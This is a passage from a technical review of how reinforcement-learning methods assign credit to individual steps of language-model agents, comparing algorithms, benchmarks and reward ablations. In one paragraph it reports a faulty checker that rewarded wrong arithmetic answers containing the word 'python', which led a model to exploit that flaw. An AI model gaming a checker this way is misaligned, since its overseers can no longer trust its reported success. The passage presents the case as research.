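Agents trained with these labels became more efficient. A 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 92.2% of household tasks, compared with 78.1% after GRPO, and its successful attempts took 7.9 steps on average instead of 11.3. The labels account for only part of the improvement, because the method also trains on edited runs with the redundant steps cut out. Leaving out the edited runs hurt performance more than leaving out the step-level credit.

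### Replacing a step

One can also replace a step rather than delete it, then let the agent continue. This shows whether a better choice was available at that point. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this with failed solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model compared its solution with a reference solution, picked out its first wrong step and wrote a single replacement. It then continued from there without seeing the reference.

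They tested this on 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts:

| Where the model continued from | Average success | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After the original wrong step | 0.0713% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.0726% | 31 |
| After the replacement | 1.56% | 80 |
| After a replacement written without the reference | 0.171% | 47 |

The first two rows show that restarting can miss a step that mattered in a real model. Success was about the same whether the run restarted before or after the wrong step, presumably because the model usually went wrong again when it chose again. Yet replacing the step raised success 22-fold.

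The replacement may also have passed on some of the reference solution, so this does not prove that the wrong step alone caused the failures. Yang and colleagues discarded replacements that contained the final answer, but a hint can help without containing the answer, and the gain was far smaller when the model wrote its replacement without the reference. Inserting an equally informative hint at another step would have helped separate the effect of the hint from the effect of removing the wrong step. Most continuations still failed after the replacement.

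A restarted agent can succeed simply because it gets another try. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a way to control for this. In one set of attempts, the experimenter replaces an action and lets the agent continue. In a second set, the experimenter restores the same state, replays the original action and lets the agent continue. The second set is a placebo because it includes the restart but not the change, so the difference between the two success rates is the effect of the replacement.

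*BranPO* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses replacement to find redundant steps in web-search agents. When a correct attempt is longer than the average correct attempt at the same question, BranPO returns to the agent's second-to-last response and samples a new ending. If the new ending reaches the right answer in fewer steps, BranPO treats the extra step as redundant and excludes it from the update, so that training does not reinforce it.

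If the agent succeeds once in a shorter run, that shows it can manage without the step, but not how often. Suppose a final search raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 90%. The test would still mark this valuable search as redundant 60% of the time. The test also examines only the last steps of an attempt, so it can't show whether a habit at the start mattered.

Zhao and colleagues took search agents to the point just before their final answer and sampled 32 new endings, in which the agent could answer or keep searching. When a question counted as solved if any of these endings was right, accuracy was 10% to 25% higher than with a single ending. Many attempts that look lost can therefore still succeed with a different ending, and an early mistake need not decide the result.

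### When either of two steps would do

Suppose the error message and the failing test both name the faulty file, and the coding agent reads both. If either is enough, removing one at a time makes no difference and both look useless, but removing both makes the agent fail. Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, avoid this by averaging a step's contribution over every order in which one could add the steps. For two steps $A$ and $B$, with $f$ the success rate when the agent takes only the steps named, the credit of $A$ is

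$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(A) - f(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(A,B) - f(B)\big]$$

In the example, $f(\varnothing) = 0$ and every other value is 1, so $\phi_A = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5$. Step $B$ also gets 0.5, and the two credits add up to the total effect. A step that never changes the result gets zero credit.

But Shapley values don't show whether a step can be dropped. If the agent needed both steps, $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ would be 0 and $f(A,B)$ would be 1, and each step would again get 0.5. A developer could safely remove one step in the first case but neither in the second. One could tell the cases apart by removing each step on its own and then both together.

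Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use the idea to separate skill from luck. In their example, the agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, while on the luck branch a coin flip decides it.

In a version with only those two actions, an agent that chooses at random might take the skill branch and then make the right last choice, earning a reward of 1.

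- Choosing the last action again at random would lower the expected reward to 0.5, a loss of 0.5.
- Choosing only the first action again would lower it to 0.75, a loss of 0.25. Half the time the agent would stay on the skill branch and still earn 1, and half the time it would face the coin flip.
- Choosing both again would lower it to 0.5, a loss of 0.5.

The first action therefore gets $\tfrac12(0.25) + \tfrac12(0.5-0.5) = 0.125$, and the last gets $\tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(0.5-0.25) = 0.375$. On the luck branch, the last action gets zero on average. Ordinary advantages also give it zero, but they give the first action zero on both branches, because a random agent's expected reward is 0.5 on either branch.

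The credit a step gets depends on the baseline policy, which supplies the alternative actions. The baseline can choose at random, follow a fixed reference, or be the agent's own policy, which Li and colleagues use in training. With the agent's own policy, a firm habit again gets little credit. If the agent habitually lists the files, for example, the baseline will nearly always list them too. Evaluating a habit requires a baseline that leaves it out. Exact calculation is impractical for long runs, since twenty steps have more than a million possible combinations, so Li and colleagues estimate the values from a sample of them.

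### Reading the record

The easiest method is to ask a person or a language model which steps went wrong. This shows only whether a step looks mistaken to a reader. Rahman and colleagues tested six models on runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. The models named the exact step in 7% to 27% of failed software-repair runs and 23% to 32% of failed terminal runs. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised the best results to 49% and 54%, respectively. On the much shorter runs in biological data analysis, exact accuracy was 37% to 63%. Within each field, the errors were also largest on the longest runs.

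The annotators agreed fairly well on where the first mistake occurred, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But in about 43% of failed runs, they found no single mistake to mark because the failure had built up gradually.

Models are much better at finding errors in mathematics than in agent runs. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write out its checks of a solution and then judge whether the solution was correct. They rewarded only the overall verdict, but the model's score for finding the first wrong step in mathematics rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. After similar training on agent runs, its accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The two tests use different measures, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

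Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to a looser link between steps and results for agents. In a mathematical solution, an invalid step usually undermines what follows, and the reader has the whole argument on the page. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or stopped looking too soon, in which case no step in the record is clearly wrong. Whether an action was a mistake can also depend on files that the agent never opened and the reader can't see.

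Newer models still have this difficulty. Shen and colleagues asked four, including GPT-6 Astra, to find the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs, and compared the answers with the success rates they had measured. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the success rate fell most. The rate did not fall at 107 of the 162 steps the models named. A human annotator did little better, as the rate did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested.

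These figures probably make the readers look worse than they were. With 16 restarts on each side, the standard error can reach 18 points, so a modest drop can easily go unnoticed. And if the agent usually makes the same wrong diagnosis, its success rate is already low before that step and does not fall there, so a reader could be right to name the diagnosis as the mistake. But the two GPT-6 models also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, so a model's judgment that a step was wrong is weak evidence that the step mattered.

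Finding mistakes is also different from finding useless steps. The annotators in Rahman and colleagues' study did not count passive reading as an error, so they could never mark an unnecessary file listing as a mistake. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, look for redundancy more directly, in written mathematics. A language model marks which later steps use each step. Credit then passes back from the final answer along these links, and mere repetition receives none. They combine this with a measure of how much each step raises the probability of the right answer. Training with the combined score shortened one model's reasoning by 8% to 31% compared with GRPO and improved its accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

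The links show what the text appears to use, which may not be what the model relied on. In the loan-approval experiment, nationality determined the recommendations but never appeared as a reason, so a map of the stated reasons would have missed it.

### Testing the opening file listing

None of these methods alone can tell whether the bug-repair agent's opening file listing is useful, left over or locked in. Three measurements can, if the developer makes them on the same set of bugs:

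1. **Force the listing.** Make the finished agent open every attempt with a listing, then let it continue freely.
2. **Forbid the listing.** Make the same agent open with something else, by sampling its first action again until it is not a listing.
3. **Retrain without it.** Train another agent from the same starting model, on the same tasks and for the same number of updates, with the listing forbidden in both training and testing.

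| Kind of step | Success with listing forced | Success with listing forbidden | Success after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 96% | 57% | 60% |
| Leftover | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Locked-in | 96% | 57% | 96% |

The locked-in row comes from the two-step model after 400 updates, and the other two rows are illustrations. If the finished agent succeeds equally often whether the listing is forced or forbidden, it doesn't need the listing. If it succeeds less often when the listing is forbidden, retraining it with the listing forbidden shows whether it could have learned to work without it.

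Forcing the agent to list the files matters even if it nearly always does so anyway, because the few attempts in which it chooses not to may involve unusually easy bugs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also forced steps, by inserting the first one or two steps of recorded successful or failed runs into new runs.

The agent may get around the ban by listing the files at turn 2 or using a search command that returns the same names, so the developer should forbid equivalent commands throughout the attempt. Resampling the action is better than returning an error, because an unfamiliar error message could lower the success rate by itself.

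A 39-point gap is easy to detect, but showing that there is no gap takes more attempts. When the success rate is near 96%, detecting a 2-point difference at two standard errors takes about 770 attempts in each condition. For the retraining comparison, the developer also needs several training runs with the listing allowed and several with it forbidden, because chance alone can make two runs differ by several points.

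If the retrained agents do worse, a useful further check is to force the listing on them. If their success rate then rises, that suggests they had lacked the information in the listing. If it doesn't rise, the result is harder to interpret, because these agents never learned to use a listing.

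## How do training methods estimate the credit of each step?

Forcing a habit, forbidding it and retraining the agent can settle whether the habit is useless, but these tests take thousands of attempts and several training runs. A training algorithm has to estimate credit for every step of every attempt, usually from attempts it has already collected. Zhang's survey, which covered 69 papers by the end of July 2026, sorts the methods by the unit that receives credit (a token, a step or a whole turn) and by how they compute it. Most methods estimate either the value of each state or the advantage of each action.

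If listing files at the start of an attempt has no effect on success, perfect credit assignment would keep the habit from spreading by chance, but only a method that also favours shorter attempts would make it rarer.

### Discounting

The simplest method multiplies the final reward by a discount for every turn that separates it from the step:

$$R_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} R$$

Discounting takes no extra computation. It gives early steps less credit and also favours shorter attempts. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the opening step receives a credit of 0.377 for a success after twenty turns and 0.397 for a success after nineteen. If the listing only adds a turn, it has a slightly negative advantage. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the average difference is about 0.01, and detecting it takes roughly 6,000 attempts.

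*Every Step Counts* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a discount of 0.98 for agents that write database queries, and standardises the discounted rewards over all steps in a group, whatever their position. If all eight attempts in a group succeeded in twenty turns each, the outcome part of the credit would be about −1.5 for every opening step and +1.7 for every final step. This does no harm on average, because it pushes all opening steps down equally, but it adds noise to a group that would give no learning signal under GRPO.

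Agents trained with this method beat those trained with GRPO by an average of 3.25 points with a 4-billion-parameter model, 2.00 with 8 billion and 1.60 with 30 billion. The method also rewards individual steps directly, so discounting may account for little of the improvement.

### Learned critics

A critic predicts the value of each state, and training adjusts it to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that follow. The change in prediction across a step, plus any reward the step earned, is the temporal-difference error:

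$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic is right, $\delta_t$ is on average the step's advantage. Generalized advantage estimation also counts the errors of later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per step:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the coding agent repairs a bug in four steps, and $\gamma$ is 1.

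| Step | Critic's prediction, before and after | Credit at $\lambda=0$ | Credit at $\lambda=0.5$ | Credit at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the files | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Read the error message | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Edit the faulty line | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Finish | 0.90, success | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. The listing then gets +0.5 in a success and −0.5 in a failure, much as in GRPO. This estimate is noisy but unbiased, because the critic serves only as a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$ most of the noise disappears, but the accuracy of the credit depends on the accuracy of the critic.

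A critic's mistakes can create a useless habit. The model from the earlier example succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and it lists the files on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If the critic can't tell easy tasks from hard ones, it predicts 0.60 at the start and 0.78 after a listing, because listings are more common on easy tasks. Although the listing has no effect on success, at $\lambda = 0$ every listing gets a credit of +0.18 and every attempt without one gets −0.18, and collecting more attempts does not correct this.

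Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, compared critics' predictions on mathematics problems with success rates measured by restarting the model. The predictions were often biased, and the critics ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance. A critic also takes a lot of memory and computation, because it is typically a second copy of the language model, with an output layer that produces one number, and developers have to train it alongside the first.

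### Restarting from intermediate states

VinePPO builds the before-and-after restart test into training, with $K$ new continuations from each state in place of a critic's prediction:

$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t), \qquad \hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

This estimate has no reward term because intermediate steps earn no reward, and it is unbiased for any $K$, even 1. In an example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, one step supplies the key insight, after which the model always reaches the right answer. VinePPO gives the later steps zero advantage, whereas GRPO would reinforce them as strongly as the insight. Most steps in the paper's sample had little or no advantage.

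The method helps less with an opening step, because the outcome is still uncertain there. With $K = 8$ and values near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.25, which is 25 times the advantage of a listing that raises success from 49% to 51%. All attempts share the opening state, so running more whole attempts is a more efficient way to reduce the noise there.

Running continuations from every state takes a lot of computation when the task is long. Eight continuations from each state of a twenty-turn attempt add up to 1,680 turns, the same number as in 84 more full attempts. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on math problems, which have shorter solutions, using models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It was more accurate than both PPO and GRPO. Each round of training took longer, but VinePPO matched the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

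In mathematics, a restart only requires feeding the partial text back to the model, whereas restarting a coding agent also means waiting for its files to be restored. It is still unclear whether a fixed budget is better spent on estimating credit precisely or on making more attempts. Zhang expects precise credit to be the better use on long tasks. That seems likely for steps after the decisive one, where restarts show that the outcome was already settled, but less likely for the opening steps.

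### Redistributing the final reward

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a network to predict the final reward from the part of an attempt it has seen so far. It then pays each step the change in that prediction:

$$c_t = \hat{R}(s_{0:t}) - \hat{R}(s_{0:t-1})$$

The changes in prediction add up to the last prediction minus the first. If the network's predictions matched those of the critic in the table, the changes would be 0, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10, the same as the credit at $\lambda = 0$. RUDDER differs by using these changes as rewards, so that each step is rewarded immediately and, in the ideal case, no further reward is expected. This removes the delay but not the bias, since a network that associates the listing with easy tasks will reward the listing. SPA-RL, one of the agent methods in Zhang's survey, applies the idea with a very small network that estimates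 progress, so it adds little computation.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, apply it to written reasoning without training a second network. They cut the reasoning into segments. After each one, they compute the probability $\hat{R}$ that the model would now give the correct answer, and the probability $\hat{v}$ that it would now write out a known correct solution. The credit of a segment is the rise in both:

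$$\sigma_t = (\hat{R}_{t+1} - \hat{R}_t) + (\hat{v}_{t+1} - \hat{v}_t)$$

The model only has to read these texts, which is much faster than writing new ones. However, $\hat{v}$ counts only the supplied solutions, so it underestimates the value of a state from which the model would succeed in another way. Ielanskyi and colleagues concede that differences in $\hat{v}$ could be meaningless when a problem has several unrelated solutions, but they expect this to be rare in mathematics. Programming problems often have several such solutions, so a step towards a correct repair that wasn't supplied could lower $\hat{v}$.

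The listing could also receive too much credit. It shows the name of the faulty file, which makes the correct repair more probable at that moment, but it didn't help if the agent was about to read the same name in the error message.

### Comparing actions taken in the same state

GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for states that several attempts at the same task have visited. It compares the discounted rewards that followed each visit and adds the result to the GRPO score:

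$$A = A_{\text{attempt}} + \omega\,\frac{R_t - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $R_t$ over all visits to state $s$, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the comparison. This adds very little computation because the attempts already exist.

Each action's score still depends on what happened afterwards in one attempt. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an online shop, where an agent clicks the same correct flavour of meat snack on the same page in two attempts. In one attempt, it completes the purchase in 8 steps. In the other, it goes back to browse and completes the purchase in 23. GiGPO gives the click a score of 3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one.

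The other example involves a useless action. An agent has to put a cooled pot on a stove, and in each of four attempts it washes the pot, which does not cool it. One attempt succeeds anyway. GiGPO gives the washing step a credit of 4.13 in that attempt and −0.74 in each of the three failures. These add up to +1.91, so training on the group reinforces washing.

AdaStep shrinks the comparison when it is unreliable. The weight that minimises the squared error is the share of the variation in reward that comes from the choice of action:

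$$w(s) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[R_t \mid s]}$$

This changes the correct click's scores to 1.07 and 0.35, and the washing scores to 0.86 and −0.56, a total of −0.82. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 9.36 points over GiGPO, with about 1% more time spent computing credit.

Neither method helps much with the opening step. Every attempt starts in the same state, so GiGPO compares the same attempts as GRPO, and the only new information is how long they took. This penalizes a listing that merely adds a turn, but other differences in length easily outweigh the penalty, as with the snacks. AdaStep gives such a choice a weight close to zero, which leaves the uniform GRPO score. Ignoring the discount, success rates of 51% and 49% give a weight of $0.0001/0.25 = 0.0004$, and rates of 60% and 40% give 0.04.

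Later steps have a different problem, because a comparison needs at least two visits to the same state. Repeat visits are common in simulated households and shops, which have few distinct rooms or pages, but a coding agent's attempts rarely reach the same state after the first few turns.

### Looking back from a success

Hindsight methods start from the result and ask how much more common an action is among successes than among all attempts. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the action once the attempt is known to have succeeded:

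$$P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, P(\text{success} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the probability of success after the action is $Q(s,a)$, and the probability of success from the state is $V(s)$. Dividing both sides by $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the hindsight ratio:

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

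If the agent starts by listing the files in half of its attempts, and succeeds on 51% of those attempts and 50% of all attempts, then 51% of its successes start by listing the files, and the ratio is 0.51/0.5 = 1.02. A step with no effect has a ratio of 1. Since $A = V(\rho - 1)$, the ratio adds no information to the advantage, but it is useful because it gives other ways to estimate the advantage.

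*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model itself to estimate each step's credit. Its method, HCAPO, adds the final outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to the action it took. This requires another pass through the model but no new attempts at the task.

HCAPO's estimate differs from the formula in its denominator, which should be the action's probability without knowledge of the outcome. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) points out that HCAPO never computes this probability. It divides by the average score of the steps in the same attempt instead. Suppose the agent lists the files with probability 0.9, whether or not the outcome is known. The true ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1. If the average step scores 0.6, HCAPO's ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a habitual action earns extra credit for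 being predictable.

RELACE removes this error by scoring the action both with and without the outcome, though its ratio is still the model's estimate. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as measuring relevance, not causal contribution. Both methods discard negative corrections in successful attempts, which protects useful steps from noise but also means that useless steps in those attempts never get less than their GRPO score.

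Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid asking the model. If an action always leads to the same next state $s'$, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, then $Q(s,a) = V(s')$ and

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{V(s')}{V(s)}$$

A step that takes the agent from a state with a 40% chance of success to one with a 50% chance has a ratio of $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$. GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio, here 0.22, so that the credits of successive steps can be added. In a successful run that starts from a 40% chance, the credits sum to $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$.

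Zhu and colleagues estimate the values by merging all attempts at a task into one graph, where each state is a node. A node's value is the average value of the nodes that follow it, weighted by how often the agent went to each and reduced by a small discount. A useful step in a failed attempt can therefore get credit if other attempts succeeded from the state it reached. The discount penalizes detours, so a listing that only adds a node should get slightly negative credit.

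GraphHCA's credit estimates are unreliable for the opening steps, partly because it standardises credit among the actions that leave the same state. If four of eight attempts list the files first and the other four go straight to the step that follows, one choice gets +1 and the other gets −1, however small the gap between their estimated values. With only eight attempts, that gap is mostly due to chance.

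The definition of a state causes more trouble. If it covers only the files on disk, listing them leaves the state unchanged, so that step has a ratio of 1 even when the agent needed the file names. If it also covers everything the agent has read, attempts that diverge rarely reach the same state again, so there is little to merge. Deleting steps from a replay similarly misses the value of steps that only gather information.

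### Signals from the model's own text

Some methods use what the model wrote, or how confidently it wrote it, to decide where credit should go. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which uses the model's uncertainty. For each step it computes the average surprise per token (the negative log-probability) and divides by the average over the attempt, giving $c_t$. It then mixes the attempt's GRPO score with GiGPO's same-state comparison:

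$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A_{\text{attempt}} + \lambda_t\,A_{\text{state}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1)$$

A step of average surprise gets 75% of its credit from the comparison, and a step at least twice as surprising gets all of its credit there. The idea is that uncertain steps are where the agent makes real decisions, so finer-grained credit at those steps justifies the added noise. The calculation reuses probabilities that training already needs, and it took 0.09 seconds of a 372-second update.

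Uncertainty is a poor way to identify useless habits. An agent that always lists the files has little uncertainty about doing so again, so this step gets the most weight on the uniform score, which is the same for useful and useless steps. High uncertainty may also reflect unusual wording rather than a difficult choice.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) estimates each turn's credit from the agent's own citations. When a search agent's context fills up, the agent writes a summary to continue from and cites the earlier turns that contained important evidence. In a successful attempt, cited turns get more credit than the rest. This bonus is larger if at least two successful attempts cite a similar turn and no failed attempt does, but it is removed if a failed attempt cites one too. Turns that only failed attempts cite can get a larger penalty.

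The comparison across attempts guards against a model that cites everything, but it does not establish that a cited turn caused the success. Yin and colleagues also assume that turns contribute independently, but two searches that found the same document do not. An uncited turn keeps its ordinary GRPO score, so a needless opening search would still be reinforced in every successful attempt, though less than the cited turns.

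### How much do agents improve?

Most of the agent methods have results on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks limited to 50 steps, and WebShop, a simulated online shop usually limited to 15 steps. The models are Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The table gives success rates from the methods' own papers or from later papers that quote them.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
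|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

HCAPO reaches 96.9% on ALFWorld with the larger model when it also spreads credit between neighbouring steps. RELACE reports 96.4% and 79.4% with the smaller model, and GraphHCA reports gains of up to 24.6 points over GRPO on ALFWorld.

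I think these large gains are good evidence that finer credit helps on tasks like these. They are much weaker evidence of which method is best. GiGPO's score on ALFWorld with the smaller model is 86.7% in its original paper, about 90.9% in the comparison that RELACE uses, and 93.3% in a later version of the software. That range of more than six points is wider than most of the gaps between the newer methods.

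Measuring GACA against the published GRPO result inflates its gain. GACA appears to beat GRPO by 24 points on ALFWorld with the smaller model. But when the agent was trained on the attempt's score alone, without the same-state comparison, it still reached 85.9%, 13 points above the published GRPO figure. The same-state comparison added 11 points within GACA's own set-up.

Few of the papers measure how much results vary between training runs. GACA's figures come from one trained model per size, and on ALFWorld each is an average over three evaluations. The reported deviation of 0.64 points for the smaller model therefore measures only variation between evaluations. GACA's developers also picked the best of many checkpoints, which scored 96.9%, compared with 92.2% at update 150. Of the 42 papers that Zhang audited in full, only 10 reported repeated training runs. Zhang also checked three representative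 papers against a reporting checklist, and none included a baseline with the same computing budget.

Evidence on search tasks is more limited. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with CARL, which updates the model only on steps where it was uncertain, scored 51.9 on one set of multi-step questions and 54.5 on another, compared with 47.0 and 49.2 when trained with GRPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, Self-Credit beat the strongest other trained agent by 8.5 points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.6 with 32 billion. The test has 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions.

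Self-Credit's lead is smaller with the larger model, as were the gains on database queries. Two cases don't establish a trend, and the models in the database study differed in type as well as size, but a 14-point gain at 1.5 billion parameters may not carry over to a frontier model. The benchmarks are also narrow. When Chakrabarti and Indurthi tested GPT-5.6 at its high setting, without training it on the tasks, it succeeded on 86.0% of ALFWorld tasks but only 25.3% of WebShop tasks. Much of what a small model learns on WebShop may therefore be the conventions of that one shop.

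A higher success rate also doesn't prove that the credit was correct. GACA's ablations on ALFWorld come closest to separating the two:

| How the two scores were mixed | Success |
|---|---|
| Attempt's score only | 85.9% |
| Same-state comparison only | 84.6% |
| Half of each at every step | 93.1% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the steps of each attempt | 88.5% |
| GACA's weights | 96.9% |

About two thirds of the gain comes from a plain average of the two scores, which does not identify the important decisions. The drop after shuffling suggests that it matters which steps get which weight. But the drop would also occur if GACA only avoided the noisiest comparisons, without identifying the steps that caused success. A more direct check is to compare each method's credit with the change in success measured by restarts, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did for critics.

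## What can be learned by removing or replacing a reward?

GACA's ablations changed how training divided the credit but kept the reward the same. In a reward ablation, the developer retrains the agent with one part of the reward removed or replaced and everything else held fixed, then compares the two agents. If the coding agent lists files less often after a term is removed, that term helped cause the habit. Different changes to the reward test different explanations for a habit.

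| Change to the reward | Example for the bug-repair agent | Hypothesis it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one term | Remove a bonus for opening the right file | That term causes the habit |
| Make it constant | Pay 1 for every attempt | Some part of training other than the reward causes it |
| Make it random | Toss a coin for each attempt | Chance or a bias in the algorithm is enough to cause it |
| Reward only the format | Pay for any patch in the right format, working or not | The habit comes from learning the format |
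| Change its shape | Pay for the share of tests passed, not only for a full pass | The habit survives because too many attempts get the same score |
| Switch a term off midway | Stop paying a bonus halfway through training | The habit needs continued reward |

With GRPO, a constant reward gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so if a habit still changes, something else must be causing it, such as an entropy bonus. A random reward changes the weights because attempts in a group get different advantages. But as Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* explains, those advantages are independent of what the model wrote.

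Removing a reward term can reveal a habit that outlasts its reward, like the image-tool calls described earlier. The result is harder to interpret when the reward is removed on only some training steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a faulty checker accepted wrong answers to arithmetic problems if they contained the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Using a reliable checker on every second training step prevented the collapse, but the model kept writing "python". Since the faulty checker still rewarded the word on the other steps, this doesn't show that the habit would survive without any reward.

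### A model that improved on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The first version of the paper also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 points from rewarding only the format.

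The model also wrote code in its solutions more often after training on uninformative rewards, although it could not run the code. The share of solutions containing code rose from 65% to more than 90%. In Qwen2.5-Math, this habit happened to accompany correct answers, but a random reward does not favour helpful habits over useless ones.

Other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi report that even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

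Part of the original gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised several papers, including this one, for understating how well the untrained model could do. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* gives the reported starting score as 49.4% and the higher one as 64.3%. If the final scores stay the same, starting from 64.3% reduces the gain from random rewards to 6.5 percentage points and the gain from correct rewards to 14.2. The gain from random rewards is then a little under half the gain from correct ones, instead of nearly three quarters.

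### How clipping could favour a common action

Shao and colleagues explain the result by clipping, a safeguard that GRPO shares with PPO. Both algorithms often make several updates from one batch of attempts. For each token, they track the ratio $r$ of its new probability to its old one, and they limit the benefit of moving that ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2:

$$\min\big(r\,\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

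When $r$ is above 1.2, a positive score no longer raises the token's probability, but a negative score still lowers it. When $r$ is below 0.8, a negative score has no further effect, but a positive score still raises the probability. Random rewards make positive and negative scores equally likely, so their effects cancel on average while $r$ is between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that range, only scores that move $r$ back towards it have an effect.

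This is unbiased only if a token's probability can leave the band on both sides. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts with a probability of 0.85. The upper edge of its band is $0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$, which no probability can reach, so the token can leave the band only at the bottom, where the remaining push is upwards. A token that starts at 0.5 can leave its band at 0.4 or 0.6, so it has no such upward bias.

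This band protects every token with a probability above $1/1.2$, or about 83%, in this way. If the coding agent opens 90% of its attempts with a listing, clipping can only make that opening more likely, whether or not the listing helps. Clipping bias has a preferred direction, unlike drift without a reward signal. The bias disappears if the developer makes a single update per batch, because every ratio is then exactly 1.

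Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found such a bias without a language model, in a choice between two equally good options. GRPO moved towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient had no such tendency. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Two algorithms without GRPO's clipping and normalisation left its accuracy flat. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed (the number that fixes a run's chance events) and lowered it with another, so its effect also depended on something less predictable than a steady bias.

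### Does clipping explain the gain?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with and without clipping. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, which is hard to explain if clipping caused the gain.

They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. The runs without clipping are better evidence than this ratio, because small biases can accumulate. Under random rewards, the ordinary part points in random directions, so its sum grows only with the square root of the number of updates, whereas a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. If the whole correction always pointed the same way, its sum would match the ordinary part's after about $17^2 \approx 290$ updates.

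The same experiment's entropy result matters more for understanding habits. The policy's entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Clipping may therefore have made the model repeat its common behaviour more often, even if it did not make the model more accurate.

### Had the model memorised the test?

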